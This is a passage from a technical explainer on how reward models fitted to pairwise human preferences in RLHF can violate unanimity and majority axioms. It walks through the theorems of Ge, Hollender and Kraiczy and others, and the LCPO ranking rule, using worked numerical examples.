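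4 × (core loss) + 3ℓ(0),

and its optimal weights are those of the core.

As ε grows from zero, the loss changes continuously. Ge and colleagues first show that very large weights can be ignored, because the disputed pairs make their loss too high. They then apply Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result on how the solutions of an optimisation problem respond to changes in the problem. Over a bounded range of weights, it guarantees that for small ε every optimal θ is close to some θ that was optimal at ε = 0. All of those give c′ a reward that is negative by a clear margin relative to its displacement, so for small enough ε the new optimum also gives c′ a negative reward. Any ranking with c′ above c therefore has a strictly higher loss, so the rule must return one with c above c′.

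The theorem also allows a few odd losses that fall below ℓ(0) when x is positive, and so reward mistakes. With these losses, two candidates and one voter are enough to produce a reversal. If a is at (1, 0), b is at (0, 1), and the voter prefers a, the rule gets a lower loss by ranking b first.

The proof requires ε to be small. In the example, the fit reverses the unanimous preference at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.5, with everything else unchanged, c′ gets a reward of about 0.02 and the fit preserves that preference. The reversal depends on c and c′ being close together compared with the pairs that the voters dispute.

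### A slip in the original proof

Ge and colleagues give the weights (1, 1) for the majority's ranking and state that these make the reward of c′ equal to (1 − δ)ε, which is positive. The correct value is −(1 − δ)ε. A voter with these weights would prefer c to c′, so the example would no longer show the reversal of a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy repeat the same weights when they describe the construction.

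A larger second weight fixes it, because weights (1, k) produce the ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c whenever k is greater than 1/δ. The example above therefore uses (1, 4) with δ = 0.5. No other step needs to change, because the loss depends only on the voters' rankings, and the weights only show that those rankings are feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues also report that one θ in the proof is incorrect but correctable, though they do not say which.

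### Why disagreement about other pairs matters

The proof shows that reversals happen but gives little intuition for why. Hollender and Kraiczy explain them in terms of the length of θ.

If voters agreed about everything, BTL fitting could not reverse a preference. Any weights that rank all pairs correctly can be scaled up until the total penalty is close to zero, whereas a single reversed pair adds at least ln 2 per voter to the penalty. This holds even when two candidates have similar features, as c′ and c do, because large enough weights turn a tiny difference in features into a large difference in reward.

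When annotators disagree about a pair, widening the reward gap indefinitely no longer keeps reducing the loss. If two voters prefer a to b and one prefers b to a, their combined loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69, where it is 1.91. At a gap of 5, the two majority voters add almost nothing to the loss, but the third adds 5.01. Each disputed pair therefore penalizes large weights in the direction of that pair. If the disputed pairs together cover all directions in the feature space, they limit the length of θ, even though the developer never set a limit. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the same thing happens with any loss that is bounded below but grows without limit as the error grows.

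Because the length of the weight vector is limited, the weights can't be large in every direction. A fit that minimises the loss makes them larger in the directions where this reduces the total penalty most, and those directions depend on two properties of the data.

In BTL fitting, each comparison pushes θ towards the preferred candidate's features and away from the rejected one's. The strength of the push is the distance between the two candidates multiplied by the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. In the six-candidate example, c and c′ are 0.11 apart, and each voter's preference for c′ pushes with a strength of 0.06. Candidates a and c are 2.24 apart, and a majority voter's preference for a pushes about 11 times as hard, even though the fitted model already ranks a above c.

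A comparison that appears more often in the data has more influence on the fitted reward. Suppose the developer repeats the comparison of c′ with c and leaves the other 14 pairs alone. With four times as many votes on that comparison, the fitted reward still ranks c above c′. With five times as many, it ranks c′ above c, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the role of the limit by removing disagreement and imposing the limit directly. Their example has one voter and three candidates, with θ fixed at length one. The voter's weights are (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1, and the candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), with δ very small. (These symbols are separate from those in the proof above.) With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the voter's rewards are 0.5 for a, 0.025 for c and 0 for b, so the voter ranks them a, c, b.

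Two of the three comparisons, a against b and a against c, point almost exactly along the first feature and have a length of about one. The third, c against b, has a length of only 0.07. As δ shrinks, the total loss approaches

2 ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + ln 2,

which involves only the first weight. Among vectors of length one, (1, 0) minimises it. For small δ the best θ is close to (1, 0), and that puts b above c.

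With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the best θ is about (1.00, 0.02), which has a loss of 1.33 and gives c a reward of −0.05. The voter's own weights, shrunk to length one, rank all three candidates correctly but have a loss of 1.68, because they leave a smaller gap between a and the other two. So limiting the size of the weights can reverse a preference even when there is only one voter. Without the limit, scaling up the voter's weights brings the loss towards zero and the reversal disappears. The example also suggests that penalising large weights, a common precaution against overfitting, could cause the same kind of reversal even when all annotators agree.

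Halpern and colleagues give a similar explanation. Each comparison pushes the fit toward both the right order and a wide margin. If each response's reward can be set independently, the fit can adjust the margins separately. But when the rewards share parameters, widening one margin may put another pair in the wrong order.

Four candidates are enough to produce a reversal. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that with three candidates in the plane that do not lie on one line, linear weights can produce any reward differences, and a finite BTL optimum fitted to complete comparisons always respects unanimity. They note that adding a copy of just one of the three can break this guarantee. In the example, a, b, c and c′ alone produce a reversal at a displacement of 0.05. They do not at 0.1, because removing a′ and b′ also removes many of the disputed comparisons.

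### How much a reversal would matter

One could object that the example is unimportant. The two candidates have nearly identical features, their fitted rewards differ by 0.04, and both are at the bottom of the ranking, so a trained model would rarely produce either.

The last point is specific to this example. The proof requires a small step in a direction that all voters like, and the step can start anywhere. Let a′ be (1.9, 1.05) and c′ be (−0.1, 0), and keep the other candidates and the voters' weights unchanged. Now all three voters prefer a′ to a, and a′ is the majority's favourite. The BTL fit assigns a reward of 0.92 to a and 0.89 to a′, so the highest reward goes to a, even though every voter considers it worse than a′.

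The next stage of training can magnify the small gap. Suppose that training follows the idealised objective described earlier and that all six candidates start out equally likely. The parameter β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. When β is 5, the trained model produces a 48% of the time and a′ 40% of the time. When β is 50, it produces a about 87% of the time and a′ about 13%.

The more serious objection is that the candidates are similar, and a reversal does little harm if two responses have almost the same features because they say almost the same thing. But distance in an embedding is only a rough guide to what people care about. Two medical answers could differ only in the position of a decimal point in a dose, and every annotator would have a strong view about which was better. The theorem does not establish whether an embedding would place such answers close together,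 or whether the difference between them would lie in a direction where changing the reward greatly increases the loss on disputed comparisons. Both are empirical questions.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 3.1 shows that a reversal can happen. Ge and colleagues chose the positions, the split of votes and the size of the displacement to produce one. The theorem does not estimate how likely a reversal is with real responses and annotators, or how many reversals a deployed reward model contains.

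Exact violations may be uncommon, because large groups are rarely unanimous. Halpern and colleagues still defend the axiom as a minimum standard. A method that fails it overrides the strongest consensus that voters can express, and every standard rule for ordinary elections satisfies it. The cause that Hollender and Kraiczy identify is also not specific to unanimity, since a preference shared by 95% of annotators can lie along a short or rarely compared direction too. Nothing in their account suggests that disagreement from the other 5% would prevent a reversal. If such near-unanimous preferences can also be reversed, counting only exact PO violations would understate the problem by an unknown amount.

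The theorem does not account for developers training the features as well as the weights, which could move c and c′ further apart. However, Hollender and Kraiczy have proved that some richer reward classes can fail in the same way.

PO violations are hard to detect in ordinary training data. If only one annotator judged each pair, the data cannot show which preferences were shared. Nasipuri and colleagues used a dataset in which five people ranked the same four statements, and found that a linear BTL fit reversed some unanimous preferences. This is evidence that reversals occur outside constructed examples, but it comes from a reward they fitted themselves on a fixed embedding, not from a reward model used to train a deployed system.

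## Would a more flexible reward model or better comparison data prevent this?

In the six-candidate example, two weights have to fit 15 comparisons of very different lengths. A developer could try to fix this with a more flexible reward model or different data. The most flexible model can assign any reward to each candidate, and that case is well understood.

### Giving every candidate its own reward

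As the first section explained, Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) fitting with unrestricted rewards ranks candidates in Borda order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for data with hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also allows a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards, because without one the best-fitting reward for a candidate that never loses would be infinite.

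At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. For every candidate a, this gives

λr(a) + Σ_{c≠a} [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0,

where σ(t) = e^t / (1 + e^t). The first term in the brackets is the model's predicted chance that a beats c, and p(a, c) is the share of votes in which a did beat c. Now move the vote shares to the right and add σ(0) = ½ to both sides:

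λr(a) + Σ_{all c} σ(r(a) − r(c)) = ½ + Σ_{c≠a} p(a, c).

The right-hand side is a's Borda score plus a constant. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(a), the same function for every candidate, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. If some pairs appeared more often than others, each term would need its own count, so the function would differ between candidates and the argument would fail.

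A linear reward meets a much weaker condition. Its minimum (without the penalty) satisfies

Σ_a x_a · (predicted wins of a − actual wins of a) = 0,

which is one equation for each feature instead of one for each candidate. Individual candidates can be far off as long as the errors, weighted by the features, cancel out. The six-candidate example shows the difference. A candidate's wins are the number of rivals that a voter ranks below it, averaged over the three voters.

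| Candidate | Average wins, out of 5 | Unrestricted reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.33 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| a′ | 3.00 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| b | 2.67 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| b′ | 2.33 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| c′ | 2.33 | 0.75 | −0.04 |
| c | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

The unrestricted fit puts c′ well above c, as all three voters do. The linear fit predicts about 1.8 wins for both c′ and c, which is too few for c′ and too many for c.

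Borda always respects unanimity, because a voter who prefers a to b gives a at least one more point than b. Unrestricted BTL fitting on balanced data therefore satisfies Pareto optimality (PO). It also inherits Borda's weaknesses, including one that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out: annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the seven-voter example from the first section, B wins with 9 points to A's 8. If the three voters who rank A, B, C claim to rank A, C, B instead, B drops to 6 points and A wins.

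A simulation tested the Borda result. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone, while each option above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. An option at 0.79 then has a Borda score of 0.89, while one at 0.81 scores only about 0.46, even though the option at 0.81 has a slightly higher average value. The fitted reward closely followed the Borda scores.

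### Other noise models, and majorities

Noothigattu and colleagues extended the positive result on unanimity beyond BTL. They studied models in which the probability of preferring a to b is F(r(a) − r(b)) for some increasing function F. BTL uses the logistic function, and the Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal distribution.

Unanimity needs a definition when the data are a pool of comparisons. Suppose *a* beats *b* 100 times, *b* beats *c* once and *c* beats *a* once, with no other comparisons. A rule that never put the loser of an undisputed comparison ahead of the winner would have to give all three the same reward, which ignores nearly all the evidence. One definition instead counts *a* as unanimously preferred to *b* if *a* wins more often than *b* against each other candidate, loses less often to each, and wins the majority of its contests with *b*. Maximum likelihood then never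 gives *b* a higher reward than *a*.

The proof is by contradiction. If the fit gave b a higher reward than a, swapping the two rewards would raise the likelihood, so the fit would not be optimal. As with Kemeny, this argument fails for linear rewards, because there may be no parameter vector that produces the swapped rewards. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that if F is differentiable and log-concave, as it is in both models, extra votes for a over b never lower a's reward relative to any other candidate's.

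Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) fails even when rewards don't have to be linear. In one example, a beats b by 3 votes to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the BTL rewards are 0 for a, 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c. b's large margin over c raises its reward above a's, even though a narrow majority prefers a to b.

Ge and colleagues note that these PMC results rely on some pairs having more comparisons than others, whereas their own results do not. But BTL can violate PMC even with equal counts. In the seven-voter example, every pair has seven votes and the majority ranking is A, B, C, yet BTL puts B first. Noothigattu and colleagues drew vote shares for three candidates at random, keeping the majorities consistent with a single ranking, and found that BTL violated PMC in 16.6% of cases and Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8%. For BTL with equal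 counts, the Borda formula gives exactly one in six. Real vote shares are not uniformly distributed, so these figures do not estimate how often deployed reward models override majorities.

A practical reward model has to calculate rewards from a response's features, because unrestricted rewards cannot be used to score new responses, but the formula can be more flexible than a weighted sum.

### Polynomial rewards

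Hollender and Kraiczy proved that polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree can still violate both PO and PMC, even with only two features and three voters. The result requires a loss that is strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero. This covers BTL's cross-entropy but not hinge loss. Each voter's own reward function is still linear and would respect every unanimous preference, but minimising the loss selects a different function.

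For degree k, the construction has k(k + 1) + 2 candidates, labelled c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. That is 8 for a quadratic and 14 for a cubic. Two of the three voters have weights (1, 0) and care only about the first feature. The third has weights (0, 1) and cares only about the second. The third voter disagrees with the other two about every pair except c₀ and c₁, where all three prefer c₀.

Suppose c₀ and c₁ are both at the origin, so they must have the same reward, and all the other rewards can vary freely. The total loss then has a unique minimum, which gives c₀ and c₁ a reward of zero and the others increasing rewards r₂, r₃ and so on, in the order the majority prefers.

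Hollender and Kraiczy now place each of the other candidates so that the function −x − y, where x and y are the two features, gives it exactly its optimal reward. This is possible even though both groups of voters want more of the features they care about. For example, a candidate at (rᵢ + j, −2rᵢ − j) gets its optimal reward, rᵢ, whatever j is. As rᵢ rises, the candidate's first feature rises and its second falls, which matches the opposed rankings.

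No reward function of any kind can have a lower loss than −x − y on these candidates. To prevent another polynomial of degree k from matching that loss, the construction places the candidates on k parallel lines, with k + 1 on each. Two polynomials of degree k that agree at k + 1 points on a line agree along the whole line. If they agree on all k lines and also at the origin, which is on none of them, they are identical, so −x − y is the only optimum.

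Finally, c₀ moves slightly, to (δ, δ). Every voter now prefers it to c₁ because it has more of both features, but the function −x − y gives it −2δ, below c₁'s zero. By the same continuity theorem as in the linear case, the new optimal polynomial is close to the old one when δ is small enough, so it also ranks c₁ above c₀. PMC fails too, because the two majority voters submit the same ranking and the fitted polynomial contradicts it.

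### Neural networks

A neural network is closer to the reward models that developers use. The second impossibility theorem of Hollender and Kraiczy covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. With w units, the reward is

β + Σᵢ αᵢ · max(0, aᵢx + bᵢy + ηᵢ).

For every width w of at least two, minimising the loss can violate Pareto optimality (PO) under some finite bound on the parameters. The theorem does not cover every bound.

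The construction again begins with two candidates at the same point and a reward function that achieves the unrestricted optimum. The difficulty is to show that every other optimal network has the same slope near that point. Each unit has a line on which its input is zero, and the w lines divide the plane into at most

q = 1 + w + w(w − 1)/2

regions. Within a region, the network's reward is linear. The constructed reward depends only on x + y and consists of w sloping pieces, each steeper than the last by a factor M. Each piece carries 3q candidates, with no three on a straight line. In any rival network that matches the optimal rewards, at least three candidates from each piece must therefore share a region. Three such points determine a linear function, so the rival network must reproduce all w slopes somewhere.

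For all but finitely many values of M, w units can do this only if their lines are all parallel. The rival's reward is therefore fully determined near the two coinciding candidates, where it must fall as x + y rises. Hollender and Kraiczy then move one of the two by δ in the first feature and 2δ in the second. Every voter prefers the moved candidate to the other, but its constructed reward falls by 3δ, and by continuity every optimal network still ranks it lower. They state the theorem only for PO, but the same example also violates PMC, because two-thirds of the voters share a ranking that the network contradicts.

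### Why fixed capacity does not help

Both proofs fix the reward class before choosing the candidates. For any degree or width, enough disputed comparisons can use up the model's flexibility, and a pair of near-duplicates can then be placed where the reward increases in the wrong direction. Unrestricted rewards avoid this because they can jump between two points, however close.

For any finite set of candidate responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign them any combination of rewards, so BTL fitting on balanced data returns the Borda ranking, which respects unanimity. A flexible enough model can therefore prevent reversals among the responses that annotators compared. But it does so by fitting each response individually, so there is no guarantee for new responses.

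The proof for networks doesn't show that a large network would fail on a dataset of realistic size, because its construction uses many more candidates as the network gets wider. It uses 27 candidates for width 2, 1,683 for width 10 and about 1.5 billion for width 1,000, though smaller counterexamples may exist. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deeper networks and to transformers with a fixed architecture, but they have not proved this, and their theorems keep the embedding fixed.

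### Evenly spread comparisons

The alternative is to keep the linear reward and change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the direction and length of the difference between the two candidates' feature vectors. In their idealised dataset, every comparison has length one, the directions cover the whole sphere uniformly, and every voter judges all of them. The total loss is

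L(θ) = Σᵢ ∫_{⟨vᵢ, x⟩ ≥ 0} ℓ(−⟨θ, x⟩) dx,

where vᵢ is voter i's parameter vector and x ranges over the directions that voter i likes.

Suppose that ℓ is convex, nondecreasing, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero, and that at least two voters have different directions. Then every θ that minimises the loss satisfies the strong version of PO, which covers all possible candidates. The condition on voters ensures that a minimum exists, because if all voters had the same direction, longer weight vectors would keep lowering the BTL loss.

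The proof relies on symmetry. Since the directions are uniform, a voter's loss for a θ of given length depends only on the angle between θ and the voter's own vector, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Now suppose that every voter likes some direction x of length one, but ⟨θ, x⟩ is negative. Hollender and Kraiczy construct another vector of the same length that is closer in angle to every voter. Reflecting θ gives such a vector in one step:

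θ′ = θ − 2⟨θ, x⟩x.

Its inner product with voter i is ⟨θ, vᵢ⟩ − 2⟨θ, x⟩⟨x, vᵢ⟩. This is larger than ⟨θ, vᵢ⟩, because ⟨θ, x⟩ is negative and ⟨x, vᵢ⟩ is positive. Every voter's loss therefore falls, so θ was not optimal. If ⟨θ, x⟩ is zero, we can shift x slightly to make it negative while all voters still like x.

For BTL, the same symmetry gives the answer exactly. At the minimum,

∫ σ(⟨θ, x⟩) x dx = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫_{⟨vᵢ, x⟩ ≥ 0} x dx.

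The left-hand side points along θ. Each integral on the right points along vᵢ and has the same length for every voter. So θ points along the average of the voters' parameter vectors, each scaled to length one. As noted earlier, such an average guarantees PO, and with ideal data, BTL fitting finds its direction from comparisons alone.

In the six-candidate example, the average points along (−0.17, 0.65). This ranks c′ above c, as all voters do. But it also ranks b′ first and a fourth, although two of the three voters submitted the same feasible ranking with a first, so it still violates PMC.

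Hollender and Kraiczy prove that PMC fails for any strictly convex loss that meets the other conditions. Their proof uses voters with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). If 51% have the first and 49% the second, PMC over all directions requires weights along (1, 0). If the shares are reversed, it requires weights along (0, 1). But the fitted weights move continuously with the shares, and with BTL they point along (0.51, 0.49) in the first case and (0.49, 0.51) in the second. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable here, since many applications would call for a compromise between the two groups.

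### How much of this is achievable

Uniformly distributed comparison directions are not enough if the comparisons vary in length. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two groups of nearly equal size, one with weights along (1, 1) and the other pointing almost exactly the opposite way. Vertical comparisons are slightly longer than horizontal ones, so less vertical weight produces the same reward gap. The fitted weights therefore tilt towards the horizontal, just far enough to oppose a direction that both groups like. However, the guarantee still holds if the lengths vary at random within a bounded range, as long as the variation does not depend on the direction or the voter.

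A developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference vector by its length before calculating the loss. This doesn't change any linear voter's preferences. In the six-candidate example, this step alone changes the fitted weights to about (0.27, 1.14) and produces the ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, which satisfies both PO and PMC. It doesn't guarantee this in general, because disputed comparisons can still outnumber the others in some directions.

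Spreading the directions evenly is harder. An embedding may have thousands of dimensions, and differences between plausible responses to real prompts probably cover only a small part of that space. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest detecting imbalances with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The developer could then reweight comparisons or collect new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy don't say how many comparisons this would take, and they report no experiments.

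They also ask whether an embedding has a natural standard of uniformity. Measuring one feature in different units makes an even spread of directions uneven without changing anyone's preferences. It also changes the average of the length-one vectors, and therefore the compromise that BTL fitting would reach. PO holds whatever units are chosen, as long as the data are uniform in those units, but the weight given to each faction depends on the choice.

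### Duplicates and single labels

Another reason to reweight the data is that developers may sample many similar responses, which can change the winner when rewards are unrestricted. Suppose a developer adds three copies of A to the seven-voter example, and votes between A and its copies split evenly. A's Borda score rises from 8 to 18.5 and B's from 9 to 18, so A overtakes B even though no voter has changed their mind.

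*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies robustness to such duplicates. As Hollender and Kraiczy report, it shows that a suitably reweighted BTL loss satisfies the paper's robustness axiom. In the simplest case, we give each of the four copies of A a weight of one quarter and multiply each comparison's loss by the weights of both candidates. The four copies then count as one candidate, and the original rewards for A, B and C minimise the new loss.

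Giving near-copies less weight does not solve the problem with linear rewards. In the six-candidate example, every candidate has one near-copy, so each would get a weight of one half. Every comparison would count a quarter as much, so the fitted reward would still put c above c′. This weighting treats small distances between candidates as unimportant, whereas dividing by length gives the comparison of c′ with c as much influence as any other. A developer who wanted both would have to decide which small differences matter to people, and neither method can determine this from distances in the embedding.

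In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) analyse training in which each pair gets a label from only one annotator, so its vote share is 0 or 1. If rewards are unrestricted and every pair has a label that matches the majority's preference, the BTL fit returns the Copeland ranking, which satisfies both PO and PMC. But if 70% of people prefer a to b, a randomly chosen annotator will contradict the majority 30% of the time.

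With linear rewards, majority labels still guarantee PMC. If the majority ranking is feasible, the labels match those of a single linear voter, and BTL fitting cannot reverse a preference when there is no disagreement. Majority labels do not guarantee PO, since Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule that uses only majority directions must sometimes violate it. The table shows what BTL fitting guarantees when the data cover every pair equally, or every direction in the uniform case.

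| Reward model | Data | PO | PMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Vote shares | Holds | Can fail |
| Unrestricted | Majority labels | Holds | Holds |
| Linear | Vote shares | Can fail | Can fail |
| Linear | Majority labels | Can fail | Holds |
| Linear | Uniform directions, equal lengths | Holds | Can fail |
| Polynomial of fixed degree | Vote shares | Can fail | Can fail |
| One-hidden-layer ReLU network of fixed width, bounded parameters | Vote shares | Can fail | Can fail |

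## Which rules for choosing a linear reward respect unanimity and majorities?

In every case considered so far, fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) loss guarantees at most one of Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC). Ge and colleagues showed that a simpler repair is not enough, then designed a rule that guarantees both. The rule orders candidates by their majority victories, treats unanimous preferences as constraints, and does not minimise a loss.

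### Penalising disagreement with majorities

The simpler repair is to keep the loss but penalise disagreement with the majority on each pair, instead of disagreement with each voter. The rule picks the θ that minimises

L_maj(θ) = Σ 1[w(a ≻ b) > ½] · ℓ(r_θ(b) − r_θ(a)),

where w(a ≻ b) is the share of voters who prefer a to b. The term 1[…] equals 1 if that share is more than half and 0 otherwise. Each pair contributes a single penalty, which has the same weight whether the majority is 51% or 99%. With cross-entropy loss, this is BTL fitting on majority labels.

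Ge and colleagues prove PMC for every nondecreasing loss, convex or not, that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere (Theorem 3.6). The proof reuses the scaling argument for voters who agree about everything. The loss is first shifted so that its lower limit is zero, which makes ℓ(0) positive. If the majority ranking is feasible, scaling up the weights that produce it then brings the total loss towards zero, while any other ranking has a loss of at least ℓ(0).

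In the six-candidate example, weights of (100, 400) reproduce the majority ranking with a total cross-entropy loss of about 0.0001. Any ranking that reverses even one majority preference has a loss of at least ln 2 (about 0.69).

This proof requires a feasible majority ranking. When none exists, the rule has to contradict some majorities, possibly including a unanimous one.

### Why majority directions are not enough

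A C1 rule uses only the winner of each pairwise majority vote, not the margin. The majority-based loss is a C1 rule, provided it breaks ties consistently. Copeland is also a C1 rule, and it satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) in ordinary elections. But Theorem 3.7 of Ge and colleagues shows that no C1 rule satisfies PO when the output must come from a linear reward.

If a C1 rule satisfying PO existed, it would also satisfy PMC. When the majority ranking is feasible, a C1 rule must return the same result as if every voter had submitted that ranking, and PO then allows only that ranking as the output.

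The proof extends the earlier seven-candidate example from three features to four. Eight candidates now sit at the ends of the axes, c₁⁺ to c₄⁺ and c₁⁻ to c₄⁻, and a* scores one fifth on every feature. In the original profiles, the majority preferences among c₁⁺ to c₄⁺ form a cycle, although Ge and colleagues write that the profile has a consistent majority ranking. The proof doesn't need the cycle, so the simplified version below omits it.

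There are five voters, and each has a favourite among the four specialists c₁⁺ to c₄⁺. Every voter ranks their favourite first, a* second, and the other three specialists next, in numerical order. The negative candidates come last, in the reverse of the voter's order for the specialists. For example, a voter who favours c₂⁺ could have weights (0.3, 1, 0.2, 0.1), which give these rewards:

| c₂⁺ | a* | c₁⁺ | c₃⁺ | c₄⁺ | c₄⁻ | c₃⁻ | c₁⁻ | c₂⁻ |
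|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1 |

Suppose that no specialist is the favourite of more than two voters. Then at least three of the five voters prefer a* to any given specialist. At least three also prefer c₁⁺ to c₂⁺, because only the voters who favour c₂⁺ disagree, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair of specialists. The majority ranking is therefore always

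a*, c₁⁺, c₂⁺, c₃⁺, c₄⁺, c₄⁻, c₃⁻, c₂⁻, c₁⁻,

however the favourites are distributed. A C1 rule has to return the same output for all of these profiles.

As in the seven-candidate example, a* lies inside the shape formed by the other candidates, so no linear reward can put it first, and the rule must place some candidate above it. If that candidate is negative, the rule violates PO because every voter prefers a*. If that candidate is a specialist, there is a profile in which nobody favours that specialist and the other three have two, two and one supporters. In that profile, all five voters prefer a* to the specialist that the rule placed above it.

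The proof needs four specialists. If there were only three and one had no supporters, every voter would rank one of the other two first. At least one of those two would then be the favourite of at least half the voters, and a* would no longer beat it.

A rule that has to place something above a* therefore needs information about which specialists have any supporters, and the majority directions do not contain it.

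### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Ge and colleagues first define leximax Copeland, which fills the ranking from the top. The first position goes to the candidate with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward can rank first. The second goes to the highest-scoring candidate that can come second given that choice, and so on. This is still a C1 rule, so it fails PO.

Leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO) adds one more kind of information, a list of all pairs on which the voters are unanimous. The algorithm is:

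1. Calculate every candidate's Copeland score and list the unanimous pairs.
2. Go through the unplaced candidates from the highest Copeland score to the lowest. For each one, check whether some θ puts it in the next position, keeps the positions already filled and respects every unanimous pair.
3. Place the first candidate that passes, and repeat until the ranking is complete.

Each check is a linear program of the kind used earlier to test whether a ranking is feasible. Suppose that c₁, …, c_r already fill the first r positions and the algorithm is testing candidate c for the next one. The program looks for a θ that satisfies

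- r_θ(a) ≥ r_θ(b) + 1 for every pair in which all voters prefer a to b;
- r_θ(c₁) ≥ r_θ(c₂) + 1, and so on down to r_θ(c_r) ≥ r_θ(c) + 1;
- r_θ(c) ≥ r_θ(b) + 1 for every other unplaced candidate b.

The procedure tests at most m candidates for the first position, m − 1 for the second, and so on, so it solves at most m(m + 1)/2 programs, or O(m²). Each program has only d unknowns, so the procedure takes polynomial time. If two candidates have the same Copeland score, it tests them in a fixed tie-breaking order.

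In the six-candidate example, two voters rank the candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The Copeland scores are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, and the only unanimous preference is for c′ over c. The two tightest constraints for putting a first are

0.1θ₁ ≥ 1 (a above a′) and −0.1θ₁ + 0.05θ₂ ≥ 1 (c′ above c).

The weights (10, 40) satisfy both, as well as all the others. They also satisfy every later program, so each candidate passes on its first test and LCPO returns the majority's ranking:

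| Candidate | a | a′ | b | b′ | c′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCPO reward with θ = (10, 40) | 60 | 59 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| BTL reward | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.04 | 0 |

The nine-candidate example shows that enforcing unanimous preferences can change which candidate comes first. Suppose that two voters favour c₂⁺, two favour c₃⁺, one favours c₄⁺ and nobody favours c₁⁺. The candidate a* has the highest Copeland score, 8, but cannot come first. Leximax Copeland therefore puts c₁⁺ first, since it has a score of 7 and can come first, but this reverses a unanimous preference for a* over c₁⁺. LCPO respects that preference and puts c₂⁺ first, followed by a* and c₁⁺. If the two supporters of c₂⁺ favoured c₁⁺ instead, LCPO would put c₁⁺ first, even though the majority directions would be unchanged.

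### Why LCPO satisfies four axioms

Theorem 4.3 of Ge and colleagues establishes that LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity.

PO follows from the constraints. As noted earlier, every voter's own ranking meets them all, so LCPO always has a ranking to return.

To show that LCPO satisfies PMC, suppose the majority ranking is feasible. Its top candidate beats all m − 1 others, its second candidate beats m − 2, and so on, so ordering the candidates by Copeland score gives the majority ranking. This ranking respects every unanimous preference, since a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. At each position, the candidate with the highest remaining score therefore passes its test, and LCPO returns the majority ranking.

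LCPO is majority consistent. Suppose more than half of the voters rank candidate a first. Then a beats every other candidate and has the highest Copeland score, so LCPO tests it first. It passes because those voters' rankings put it first and satisfy all the constraints.

LCPO satisfies winner monotonicity. Suppose that it ranks a first, and then one voter moves a up. No other candidate's Copeland score rises, so any candidate now tested before a was also tested before a in the original profile, and failed. These candidates still fail, because the change removes no constraints. Unanimous preferences between other candidates and for a over others remain, and no other candidate was unanimously preferred to a, since a could not then have come first. The change can create new unanimous preferences for a, but any ranking that starts with a satisfies those, so a still passes and comes first.

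LCPO violates separability, which requires that if two groups of voters get the same ranking, the combined group gets it too. The counterexample from Ge and colleagues has seven candidates, placed so that every ranking is feasible and LCPO coincides with Copeland. In a group of five voters, b beats a by 4 votes to 1, but a has more pairwise victories overall, with a Copeland score of 5 to b's 4. In a group of three, a beats b by 2 votes to 1 and has a score of 6 to b's 5. LCPO gives both groups the same ranking, with a first. In the combined group, b beats a by 5 votes to 3 and has a score of 6 to a's 5, so b comes first.

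### Kemeny and plurality in the linear model

Linear Kemeny returns the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements. It satisfies PMC because a majority ranking has the fewest disagreements of any ranking. It satisfies separability because a ranking's disagreements with two groups add up, so a ranking with the fewest disagreements for each group also has the fewest for both together.

It fails PO because of a trade-off between pairs. The counterexample from Ge and colleagues has seven features and 20 candidates, divided into one group of two and six groups of three. The candidates' features shrink so steeply from group to group that every voter ranks the groups in the same order, so rankings can differ only in how they order candidates within each group. Ranking candidate 1 above candidate 2 requires θ₁ > θ₂. Ranking candidates 3, 4 and 5 in that order requires θ₂ > θ₃, and so on to the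 last group, which requires θ₇ > θ₁. These seven conditions form a loop, so no θ satisfies them all, and every feasible ranking that keeps the groups in order reverses the order within at least one group.

There are six voters. Each reverses a different group of three, and all of them prefer 1 to 2. If the output reverses 1 and 2, it disagrees with six voters on that pair and with one voter on the three pairs in each of the other groups:

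6 + 6 × 3 = 24.

If it reverses one group of three instead, it disagrees with five voters on three pairs there and with one voter on three pairs in each of the remaining five groups:

5 × 3 + 5 × 3 = 30.

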